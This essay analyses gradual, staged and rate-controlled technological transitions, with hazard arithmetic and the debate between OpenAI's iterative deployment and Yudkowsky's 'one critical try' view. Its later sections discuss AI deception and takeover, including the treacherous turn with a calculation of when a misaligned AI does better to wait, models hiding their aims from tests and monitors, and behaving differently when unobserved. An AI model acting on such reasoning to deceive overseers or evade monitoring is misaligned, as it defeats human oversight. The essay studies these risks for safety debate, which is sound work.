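# Gradual, staged and rate-controlled technological transitions

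## The single-date model and what changes when pace is the choice

A technological transition is a change in a society's technology, as when steam replaced muscle or states acquired nuclear weapons. Some transitions could cause a catastrophe so large that nobody would get a second try. Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, have given much of their attention to one such transition, the arrival of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Engineered pathogens and deliberate interference with the climate raise similar problems.

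In many formal models of a dangerous transition, the only choice is the date on which to cross. Crossing may become less dangerous with time, but waiting has its own dangers, so the best date balances the two. Other work treats the transition as gradual and lets people choose how quickly to raise the technology's capability, how often to pause and assess it, and which parts to build first. The hope is that one large unknown risk becomes several smaller ones, and that people learn enough from the early ones to make the later ones safer. Simple arithmetic, starting from a distinction between two kinds of risk, shows when this could work.

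### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk comes from remaining in a given condition, and it grows with the time spent there. Step risk, which some authors call transition risk, comes from making a particular advance, however long the advance takes.

The standard example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. The chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029 because the exposure lasts longer (*State vs. step risk*, EA Forum reference entry), which is a reason to end state risks early. Step risks give no such general reason to hurry or delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) counts nuclear war as a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a step risk.

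*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without treatment, the patient faces a small chance of a fatal heart attack every day, which adds up over time (state risk). Bypass surgery carries a much larger chance of death within a few hours (step risk), but if it goes well, the patient gets many years of better health. A patient who expects surgeons to improve may do well to wait, but must decide how long.

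### The best date to cross

The simplest version of the problem needs only two quantities. One is a background hazard rate *h*, the chance per year that some other catastrophe strikes, given that none has struck yet. The other is *r(t)*, the probability that the crossing itself causes a catastrophe if people cross at time *t*. Safety research makes *r(t)* fall over the years. If the crossing goes well, the model treats all later danger as over. The chance of surviving the wait is e^(−*ht*), so the chance that everything goes well is

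*W(t)* = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r(t)*).

Each further year of waiting slightly lowers the survival factor and slightly raises the safe-crossing factor. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe crossing exceeds *h*, and the best time to cross is when the two rates are equal. Bostrom attributes this model to Binder (2021), and the condition can be called Binder's rule.

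The rule compares *h* with the growth of the chance of success, not with the speed at which the risk falls. Cutting the crossing risk from 2 percent to 1 percent halves the risk but raises the chance of success only from 98 to 99 percent. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile even when safety research keeps halving the risk on schedule.

Suppose that crossing today would carry a 20 percent risk, that research lowers the risk at a rate of 10 percent a year, and that the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. At first, a year's delay improves the odds of a safe crossing by about 2.5 percent and adds only 0.1 percent of background risk, so waiting is worthwhile. The gain and the added risk are equal after 30 years, when the crossing risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Crossing then gives a 96 percent chance that everything goes well, against 80 percent for crossing at once and about 90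 percent for waiting a century. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year instead, the best time to cross is after about eight years, at a risk of 9 percent, with an overall chance of success of 84 percent. With a background hazard *h* and research progressing at a steady proportional rate *k*, the risk worth accepting is *h*/(*h* + *k*), and the starting risk affects only the length of the wait.

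So the answer depends heavily on the size of *h*, which nobody knows well. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have carried a risk of about 50 percent, and that each year of research would reduce that risk by roughly one percentage point. Natural hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together pose a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year. If those were the only hazards, a year's delay would, by McAleese's guess, remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added. Only human-made state risks could be large enough to favor haste.

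According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state risks of the world before AI were low relative to the step risk from AI. The notes also include an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect something like 10^22 stars but no sign of any civilization spreading among them, so some obstacle must prevent almost every star from giving rise to a spacefaring civilization. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future, it is probably not a runaway AI, since a runaway AI would itself spread and be visible. Some earlier danger would then be much worse than it looks, and *h* would be much larger. The argument relies on a disputed way of reasoning from one's own existence and yields no annual rate to put into the formula, but it shows how far opinions about *h* can reasonably differ.

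Whatever the model's other parameter values, if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, a society that waits forever is certain to suffer a catastrophe. It should therefore make the transition eventually, however poor its chances of surviving it.

### From a date to a path

The single-date model treats the transition as instantaneous. Bostrom acknowledges this simplification in a footnote to his 2026 paper, where he writes that there may be no specific moment of launch but instead "a more continuous and distributed process of incremental advances", along with deployments and integration into the economy. He expects the structure of the problem to carry over to such cases. Even his more elaborate version, which divides safety progress into phases before and after the technology becomes available, ends in a launch.

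When pace is the choice, danger still builds up with time, and advances still bring dangers of their own. But a launch has no speed, so the single-date model cannot represent how fast to go. Its state risk also comes only from elsewhere, from wars, plagues or asteroids, whereas in a transition that takes time, the half-built technology is itself a source of state risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory dividing its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The technology is the main source of state hazard in that model, because the longer an AI system of a given capability is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.

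To handle a path, put the capability of the technology on a scale and add up the hazard over every level the society passes through:

*H* = Σ (state hazard at each level × time spent there) + Σ (step hazard per unit of capability × units gained).

The total *H* is the cumulative hazard, and the probability of catastrophe somewhere along the path is 1 − e^(−*H*). Hazards are convenient because, unlike probabilities, they add. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 11 percent.

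The state term takes this form because of a change of variable from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which sums the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years. The time spent at each level is the inverse of the speed at which society passes through it, so a society that moves through a dangerous stretch twice as fast incurs half the state hazard there. In Gan's account, the step term depends on how far the frontier moves, not on how fast.

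Take a transition with a total step hazard of 0.10 and a state hazard of 0.01 for every year the transition lasts.

| Path | State term | Step term | *H* | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, nothing learned | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 10.4% |
| Five years, nothing learned | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 13.9% |
| Five years, step term cut by 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 10.4% |
| Five years, step term cut by half | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 9.5% |

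If nobody learns anything along the way, stretching the same advance from one year to five adds about three and a half percentage points of risk and has no benefit. Each of the four extra years adds 0.01 of hazard, so the slower path has to remove 40 percent of the step hazard to break even.

The risk added by a slower pace depends on the state hazard. At 0.001 a year, the four extra years add 0.004, which a 4 percent reduction in the step term would offset. At 0.03 a year they add 0.12, which is more than the whole step term, so no amount of learning could make the five-year path the safer one. Two people can therefore agree entirely about the step and still disagree about the pace, because one thinks the half-built technology is dangerous to live with and the other thinks it is mostly harmless.

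The same rule applies to a pause. The step term stops growing while the state term keeps growing, and the remaining step hazard is still there when the pause ends.

All of this assumes that the step hazard is the same at any speed, but it can vary with speed even if no one learns anything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for the possibility that several risky experiments are more dangerous, or less, when run at once than when run one after another. If they are more dangerous at once, spreading them out lowers the step term. In the simplest case the experiments are independent, and an acceleration that only brings their dates forward does not change their total risk.

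### Pace, staging and order

"Going gradually" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one is often no argument for the others.

Rate control limits pace, the amount by which capability may rise per unit of time. This lengthens the time spent at capability levels where the limit binds, so it always adds to the state term.

Staging divides the advance into partial steps, with a decision after each about whether to continue. A path can be slow without stages, if capability rises a little every week and nobody ever decides whether to continue. It can also be fast with many stages, if a company releases ten successively stronger systems in a year and reviews each one. Dividing an advance doesn't by itself change the total hazard. Ten steps with a hazard of 0.01 each add up to 0.10, the same as one step that carries all the hazard, if people take all ten regardless. Staging adds the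 chance to change course partway, for example after the third step.

People can change the order in which technologies arrive without changing the overall pace, for instance by supporting vaccines and discouraging techniques that make pathogens easier to engineer. McAleese recommends this approach, called differential technological development, as a way to reduce total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat it separately from speed, because their argument that acceleration lowers state risk assumes that all technologies speed up together.

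They give an example of what happens otherwise. The hazard is the level of a dangerous technology, which grows with time, multiplied by a protective factor of 1/(1 + *t*)², which nobody can speed up. If the technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and civilization has about a 14 percent chance of lasting. If it grows as 1 + *t* to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The faster growth brings only the danger forward, whereas a general speed-up would also have brought the protection forward.

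### Two ways to learn, and what each costs

Advancing slowly or in stages adds state hazard, so it can be worthwhile only if something along the way makes the remaining advance safer. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two sources of information about a new technology. Learning by doing comes only from scaling the technology up, through further development or wider deployment. Learning by waiting comes with time while the scale stays fixed. A company that opens an AI system to a million people may discover misuses that a hundred testers never thought of. Researchers who spend another year on the same system, with the same hundred testers, may find a flaw they had missed.

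Learning by doing risks an irreversible step into something harmful, while learning by waiting delays whatever good the technology would have done. In the hazard sum, learning by waiting adds to the state term, while learning by doing adds to the step term because the lesson arrives only after capability has gone up.

Scale and time are hard to substitute for each other. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator and the firm move on a grid of scale and time, and increasing either one never destroys information. A small trial that runs for years and a large rollout that runs for weeks each reveal things the other does not. Even together, they may miss what a large rollout over years would reveal, such as a side effect that takes a long time to appear. Later findings can also change the meaning of an earlier, reassuring result at small scale. A staged transition that observes each stage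 only briefly can therefore find no problems at any stage and still miss slow harms.

Koh and Sanguanmoo note that slow scaling gives people time to reduce harms as well as learn about them, since laws, institutions and technical remedies such as vaccines or AI safety methods take years to build. The falling risk *r(t)* in the single-date model combines learning about harms with reducing them, and both progress with time regardless of what anyone builds. Bostrom separates the two when he adds safety tests to his own model, and he finds that the choice to make in advance is then a policy of launching early if the tests go well and holding back if they go badly, rather than a date.

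A path with stages is a policy of the same kind, except that some of the tests are steps in the dangerous direction. In the five-year example, people have to learn enough from those tests to cut a step hazard of 0.10 by at least 0.04, and they have to learn it while there is still hazard left to remove. Whether that happens depends on the technology and on the people who control it.

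## The case for small steps

Four writers gave the best-known arguments that people can learn enough from small changes to make larger ones safe. Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom wrote about government, David Collingridge and Aaron Wildavsky about technology, and each attached a condition to the argument. OpenAI has since adopted a version of the argument as its public reason for releasing a series of increasingly strong AI systems.

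### Small changes in government

The philosopher of science Karl Popper compares two kinds of reformer in "Ideal and Reality in Society", a lecture he wrote in 1940 that the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. The utopian draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds all of society to match it. The piecemeal reformer looks for the worst existing evils and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts.

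Popper argues that utopians don't know enough to rebuild a whole society. Nobody has done it often enough to know what happens, and people learn such things only by making mistakes. The piecemeal reformer makes mistakes too, but "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult". In a passage that the economics site Econlib quotes, Popper describes this reformer as proceeding step by step and comparing the expected results with the actual ones.

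Popper argued that an experiment can be realistic without remodeling everything. A new tax or a new kind of life insurance is a small experiment that operates among all the other institutions, so the reformer finds out how it fits with them. Popper accepted the utopian objection that socialism in one village would not show how socialism would work in a country, since he thought the village was as artificial as a laboratory, but he denied that this made all small experiments useless.

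The method works only if complaints reach the person in charge. A ruler who discourages criticism cannot find out whether his measures work as he intended, and a project that inconveniences many people for years more or less forces him to discourage it. Popper also argued that engineers can design a complicated machine as a whole because years of small improvements to earlier machines have taught them how, but "even then only within the realm of these experiences".

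Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued for small steps in government policy in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). The University of Utah course page *Muddling Through* compares the two methods he described. An official using the root method first settles on values and then analyzes which policy would best achieve them. An official using the branch method chooses values and policies together, by comparing a few options that differ only slightly from current policy. Lindblom thought that officials nearly always use the branch method, whatever the textbooks recommend, and that they are right to.

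Charles Lindblom expected any policy to achieve only part of what its makers hoped, and to have consequences they would rather have avoided. Small changes protect policymakers because they know from past steps roughly what another similar step will do, and they never need to predict far beyond what they know. Each new step also lets them test their predictions about the last one, and they can often repair a mistake fairly quickly.

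Officials who compare only a few options will overlook some of the consequences. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, an article on Lindblom's ideas, his answer was that every important interest has a watchdog, so some other office or pressure group will defend whatever one office neglects. The method therefore depends on people noticing when a policy harms them and having enough influence to oppose it. Lindblom also admitted that officials who take only small steps may miss an excellent policy that no series of small steps leads to.

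### Technologies that stay correctable

A technology is usually harder to take back than a law. Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other industries, habits and investments have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

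Collingridge argued that people who are ignorant of a technology's consequences should prefer options whose faults will show up quickly and cost little to correct, and should keep alternatives in working order. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. In *The Management of Scale* (1992) he listed features that make a technology inflexible, including large units, long construction times, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure, all of which nuclear power had.

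Collingridge requires that a technology remain correctable after it has spread, and someone has to arrange that in advance. Small steps do not meet this requirement if each one locks in the step before it.

Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) against allowing new things only after they have been proved safe, a rule he called "trial without error". Since nobody can know beforehand everything a new thing will do, the rule, applied strictly, would forbid nearly everything new, including things that would have made people safer. The same activity often both increases and reduces risk. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it for the rest of the day, so banning it to prevent heart attacks during runs would also take away the protection.

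People therefore have to search for safety by trying things. When many people independently try something small, most of the failures are small too, and others can learn from them. Wildavsky thought a society could avoid or reduce large dangers by taking small risks like these. People who divide a transition into steps hope for the same result.

Wildavsky did not recommend trial and error for everything. He distinguished anticipation, preventing a danger before it does damage, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they have appeared. Anticipation makes sense where people can predict the danger with confidence and have a remedy that works. Where they are guessing, money spent on preventing the wrong dangers leaves them less able to deal with the real ones. Wildavsky also quoted the philosopher Robert Goodin, who had argued against nuclear power that trial and error suits only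 cases where errors will be small and people can recognize and correct them at once. Wildavsky would not turn these conditions into a general bar on risky trials, but the case for releasing AI in stages now rests on similar ones.

### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger AI systems and using what each release teaches to make the next one safer. OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents it as the best way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to learn from weaker versions so that it would less often have only "one shot to get it right". Like Lindblom, it distrusted long-range plans, because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far and the right decisions would depend on a path that nobody could foresee.

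OpenAI had published a fuller account by March 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on it. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AGI will arrive. OpenAI used to expect a discontinuous moment, when systems that had only ever solved toy problems would suddenly change the world. If that view is right, developers can only practice for the moment by treating weak systems with far more caution than they appear to need. OpenAI says it acted on this view when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator.

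OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". According to OpenAI, people who expected a discontinuity saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn. Someone can therefore favor early release out of caution, provided they expect the last steps to resemble the earlier ones.

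OpenAI's statements, taken together, claim four benefits for the method.

The most direct argument for small steps is that developers find errors while they are still small. Laboratory tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few of its own staff access to a model built to work for long periods, saw failures that its tests had missed, and paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and added safeguards before restoring limited access. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers need to pair tests with limited, closely watched use.

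Small steps also give society time to adapt. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition lets people try the systems for themselves, gives governments time to regulate, and lets the public work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, crash tests and driving licenses. This kind of adaptation is resilience in Wildavsky's sense. Altman uses the same word in *Our principles* (2026) when he discusses models that could make it easier to create a new pathogen. He argues that no AI laboratory can deal with that danger alone, so society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen.

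A third benefit is that researchers can test safety methods on real, capable systems. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives two examples of safety methods that came out of general progress in AI: training on human feedback, which made early AI assistants usable, and monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which was impossible until models reasoned in writing.

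The fourth benefit is that no large stock of unused capability builds up. If a company improved its systems for years without releasing any, the public would face the whole advance at once when it finally released one. OpenAI says more generally that it prefers a gradual transition to a sudden one, and Altman thinks society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability".

These benefits come from different kinds of step. To test a safety method on a strong model, a company has to train the model but need not sell it. Finding unexpected behavior takes some real use, though a few hundred employees may be enough. A company could therefore learn most of the lessons about a model's behavior without a public launch, but society needs one in order to adapt. OpenAI allows for such distinctions when it considers releasing a risky future model only to trusted users, keeping it in a controlled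 setting, or withholding it and publishing only the tools it invents.

OpenAI has remained committed to the method and has added to it. Altman calls iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out, though not its only safety strategy. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI applies the same reasoning to law, much as Lindblom might have. It asks governments to adopt the safeguards people already agree on, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as AI improves.

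By September 2026 OpenAI was also asking for more evidence in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any of the largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. The proposal moves some way toward the proof in advance that Wildavsky warned against.

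### The argument in six premises

OpenAI's critics have asked who should have to prove what. Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, argued that the 2025 post tips it toward releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune reported. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers doubt that anyone can rehearse the decisive step, published MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which objects that the plan to survive superintelligence "relies on unproven assumptions". Written out, the assumptions are these:

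1. The harms that a weaker system causes are survivable.
2. Those harms resemble the harms that a stronger system would cause.
3. People notice them.
4. People have time to fix the cause before the next step.
5. If they cannot fix it, the developer stops.
6. People can undo a step, or at least halt it where it stands.

If all six conditions hold, advancing in steps should carry less risk than making the same advance all at once. In the hazard sum, survivable early harms keep the step hazard of the first stages low, while resemblance, notice and time to repair reduce the step hazard of later stages. The developer's willingness to stop and the ability to reverse matter when the lesson from one stage is that nobody knows how to make the next one safe.

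OpenAI openly states that small harms are survivable (premise 1), but only as a fact about the present. In its 2023 post, it calls the stakes relatively low and adds that the balance could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. In its 2025 post, it describes harms that range up to irrecoverable ones and says that the stakes rise as AI becomes more powerful. Popper made a similar assumption about reforms of single institutions.

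Premise 2, that small harms resemble large ones, is mostly implicit. The continuous picture of AGI depends on it, since a developer can learn about the next system from the current one only if the two are alike in relevant ways. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, but does not say how much they carry over. Popper and Lindblom were more explicit about the limit. Popper confined large plans to the range of past experience, and Lindblom thought officials could predict only the effects of steps similar to past ones.

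OpenAI now states that people must notice the harms (premise 3) and treats this as work to be done. In its 2026 account of long-running models, it credits its discoveries to limited, monitored deployment. Popper relied on citizens who were free to complain, and Lindblom on watchdogs. Neither had to consider a system that can affect what its observers see, as AI can. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring its models' reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning.

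The company says that fixing the cause (premise 4) takes time, but it does not promise that the time will be available. Altman writes that society and technology have to evolve together, "and that requires time". According to the 2023 post, AI able to speed up its own progress could make the final stages go quickly even after a slow start. That would leave the least time for repairs when the systems are strongest. The post proposes that the leading developers coordinate to slow down at critical junctures.

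Pachocki promises that the developer will be ready to stop (premise 5), writing that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and that confidence in safety has to constrain the growth of AI systems. He also thinks broader interventions are necessary. Altman and Pachocki want an international organization that could slow development when necessary, because the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape".

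OpenAI's statements about undoing a step (premise 6) concern systems it runs itself. The 2023 post mentions pulling a model from use, and the 2026 account calls for "the ability to pause or roll back". A company cannot pull back a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. For such models, the 2025 post recommends that developers consider before release how a malicious person might modify them.

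None of these statements is a claim that a society could undo its adaptation. As people build AI more thoroughly into their work and institutions, they get more of the second benefit, but the technology also becomes harder to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and he wanted to prevent it above all.

The six premises also omit the state risk that builds up while developers learn. Pachocki comes closest to discussing it. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. If that is right, some of the danger that accumulates during a slow advance comes from other developers' systems, and a company that pauses to learn is still exposed to it.

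## The case that the decisive step cannot be divided

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, accepts that companies can release AI in steps and learn something from each one, but he denies that the steps divide the danger. He thinks almost all of it comes when an AI system becomes able to overpower humanity, and that nobody can test this at a smaller, survivable scale. In the hazard sum, nearly all of the step term would then come from one indivisible step, and dividing the progress before it into fifty smaller steps would leave it about as dangerous as before.

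### One critical try

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that developers have to solve alignment, the problem of building an AI system that pursues what people want, on the "first critical try". A try is critical if the system is so capable that wrong aims would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. One of his examples is a system that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

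He doesn't think the problem is unsolvable. He expects that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, as they usually do in science. But here nobody would survive the most informative failure to learn from it.

Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot train an AI system whose mistakes are lethal, because training means running the system, judging what it does and adjusting it. They have to train it while it is too weak to threaten anyone even if its aims are wrong, and then rely on its good behavior carrying over to a level at which they have never trained anything. Iterative deployment also depends on small harms resembling large ones, and he thinks the resemblance fails at this point.

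Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, center their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on the gap between the two levels. Before the gap, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals. After it, a superintelligent AI must never try to kill everyone, "because it would succeed". The book's online supplement compares the problem to choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country. His colleagues could first test him as mock dictator of a town, but they would learn little, because abusing a pretend office in front of neighbors who can still throw him out is a very different choice from ordering a real army to oversee the next election.

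### Why small steps leave the gap open

Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot close the gap by making each step so small that the first dangerous system barely differs from the last safe one. The important changes are in how much harm a failure would do and how much the AI could gain, and both can be enormous even when capability hardly changes. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether to trust that person with a billion. The borrower is no smarter the second time, but a thief can tell which sum is worth stealing. He wrote in an online discussion of the book that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them".

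He develops the point with historical cases in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers had experience from earlier probes, could test the hardware in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly, but none of their tests reproduced eleven months of slow leaking in space.

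Yudkowsky uses the fall of France in 1940 to answer people who say that AI developers will get many tries. France fought many battles and could survive losing some of them, but it had only one chance to prepare correctly for the war as a whole. It had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts designed around the lessons of the previous war, and the German army came through the lightly defended Ardennes forest instead. The invasion was gradual, one battalion after another, but this did not help France because nobody could redesign the defenses between battalions.

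These cases show that a project can be made of many survivable parts and still allow only one attempt, but not how likely that attempt is to fail. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, Germany's plan in 1940 was just as much a single attempt, and it worked. Yudkowsky himself says that most space probes succeed. His near-certainty about AI depends on the further claim that developers understand what goes on inside their systems far less well than NASA understood space.

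### An AI with a reason to wait

A Mars probe does not behave differently because it is being tested, but an AI system might. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the resulting problem the treacherous turn. Suppose an AI has aims that its developers would dislike. While it is weak, it does best by cooperating, because they could otherwise shut it down or retrain it. As it gets smarter, it gets better at cooperating. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, cooperation no longer serves its aims, and it strikes without warning.

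Bostrom imagined a society that, over years of using self-driving cars and other machines, learns that smarter systems have fewer accidents. This is true of every system people have seen, but they keep believing it after it stops being true. A staged transition could therefore have its best safety record just before the catastrophe.

Whether an AI would wait depends on its chance of success if it acts now (*p*), its chance if it waits until it is stronger (*P*), and the chance that its aims survive until then (*s*). If it could not try again after failing, waiting is better whenever *p* is less than *s* × *P*. With a 10 percent chance now and a 95 percent chance later, waiting is better as long as *s* is above about 10.5 percent.

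An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months with something quite different might fall below that figure. It could then make a poor early attempt, which people would survive and learn from. A commenter on the book who largely agrees with Yudkowsky accepts this possibility. But if the AI expects its successors to share its aims, *s* is high, and it can leave the attempt to them. The treacherous turn therefore requires an AI that has lasting aims, understands its situation and has some reason to think those aims will outlive the next round of training.

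Deception would also make other problems harder to find. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guesses that deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem. If so, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence first arise after AI systems have begun trying to look better than they are. Researchers could try to provoke the late problems early, in the laboratory, but this would help only if they guessed correctly which problems were coming and their solutions kept working outside the laboratory.

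### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks an AI catastrophe may well be an abrupt coup, and he accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from that claim to a much stronger one, that nobody can learn anything about alignment before that try. Yudkowsky rejects the stronger claim in his 2026 essay, writing that NASA did learn from earlier probes but had not learned enough.

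Christiano gives several reasons to expect people to learn a good deal. Developers keep training as capability rises, so they never need good behavior to carry over from a weak system to a much stronger one in a single step. An AI that hid its abilities while it waited would do badly in training, which rewards impressive results. By the time an AI can design molecular machines, developers will have seen other AIs do slightly less impressive things. This last argument is stronger for abilities than for aims, since an AI can perform as well as possible on every task and still conceal what it wants.

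Christiano argues that researchers can study deception by AI systems in advance. In his view, people die if researchers fail to solve it, whatever other problems remain, and if they do solve it, they can observe those other problems. Deception's potential to hide other problems therefore adds little to the total risk. He also expects AI systems to speed up alignment research considerably before they become catastrophically dangerous.

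Christiano is much less confident about institutions. A company can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market will not force it to find a solution in time. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

Other critics reject the idea of a single decisive test. According to the AI researcher Sam Marks, each level of capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, which people can lower substantially by preparing with the weaker systems of the previous level. This repeats for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe occurs or people can safely leave the work to AI systems.

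Having several critical tries does not by itself make the transition safe. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects more than one, but in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay he points out that two independent tries with a one-third risk each would more likely than not end in failure (the probability is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 percent). He suggests two ways to improve the odds. Developers can make a critical try less novel by testing very similar systems in very similar conditions, without letting the systems know they are being tested. They can also make it less critical by adding enough monitoring and redundancy that people would survive a failure.

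Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that the book's division into before and after does not fit the evidence, because AI capabilities have grown continuously. He says people will have stronger AI to defend themselves with as the dangers grow, and he expects them to see increasingly large accidents well before one could kill everyone. In the comments, he extends the comparison with Bob, writing that there will be many generations of Bobs, each with more responsibility than the last, from intern to manager to mayor. For all of them to seem perfectly helpful until the final day, each would have to hide its intentions without ever slipping, while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak considers that possible but highly unlikely. If people fail, he expects them to have had many chances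 and missed them all.

One commenter answered Barak with an example in which AI systems above some capability level *X* can reliably hide their aims, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level *Y*. Researchers can then study deceptive systems only below *X*, while their methods have to work up to *Y*. The systems they catch may also differ from those they miss. In this example, researchers stop learning useful lessons at *X*, however gradual progress is.

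*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that the alignment techniques used on OpenAI's GPT-3 do not need to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only need to manage the shift from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then the shift to the next model. It adds that the sudden jump in capability Yudkowsky expected has not come, even though AI already does much of the work in AI research. A critic replied that developers' checks for bad aims rely heavily on models being too weak to hide them, and that models are becoming better at hiding them.

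### What the two sides disagree about

Nearly everyone agrees that a world in which mistakes are survivable differs from one in which they are not. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote in the 2025 discussion that the two might still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The dispute is about how much evidence, if any, behavior below the dangerous level provides about behavior above it.

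Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI system would seize power if it could. A system with good aims passes every test, and one with bad aims passes with probability *q*. After the system passes, the chance that its aims are bad is

0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8).

If *q* is 1, the chance is still 20 percent and the tests have provided no information. If *q* is 0.5, the chance falls to 11 percent, and if *q* is 0.1, to about 2 percent. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, *q* is close to 1. Barak argues that *q* must be small over a whole series of models. If each of ten generations had a 90 percent chance of hiding its aims, all ten would succeed 35 percent of the time, and a clean record would lower the chance from 20 percent to 8 percent.

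That calculation treats the ten chances as independent. If every system above level *X* hides its aims without fail, the later tests add nothing. Developers can also raise *q* through training. Yudkowsky warns that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have better thoughts and partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Barak and Christiano's view would gain support if researchers kept catching clumsy attempts at deception in weak systems, found a remedy, and then saw it work on several stronger generations without new patches. The support would be strongest if researchers could confirm this by examining the systems' internal workings, because that evidence does not depend on how a system chooses to behave. Barak also predicts that any tendency to pursue hidden aims will change gradually between generations and become visible long before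 superintelligence.

Other observations would favor Yudkowsky. A model with a clean record might turn out to have behaved differently whenever it believed nobody was watching. A problem that developers had fixed might return in a stronger system, as *AGI Ruin* predicts, or one jump in capability might break several safeguards at once. A drop in test failures alone favors neither side once a system can recognize a test, because honest and deceptive systems would both produce it.

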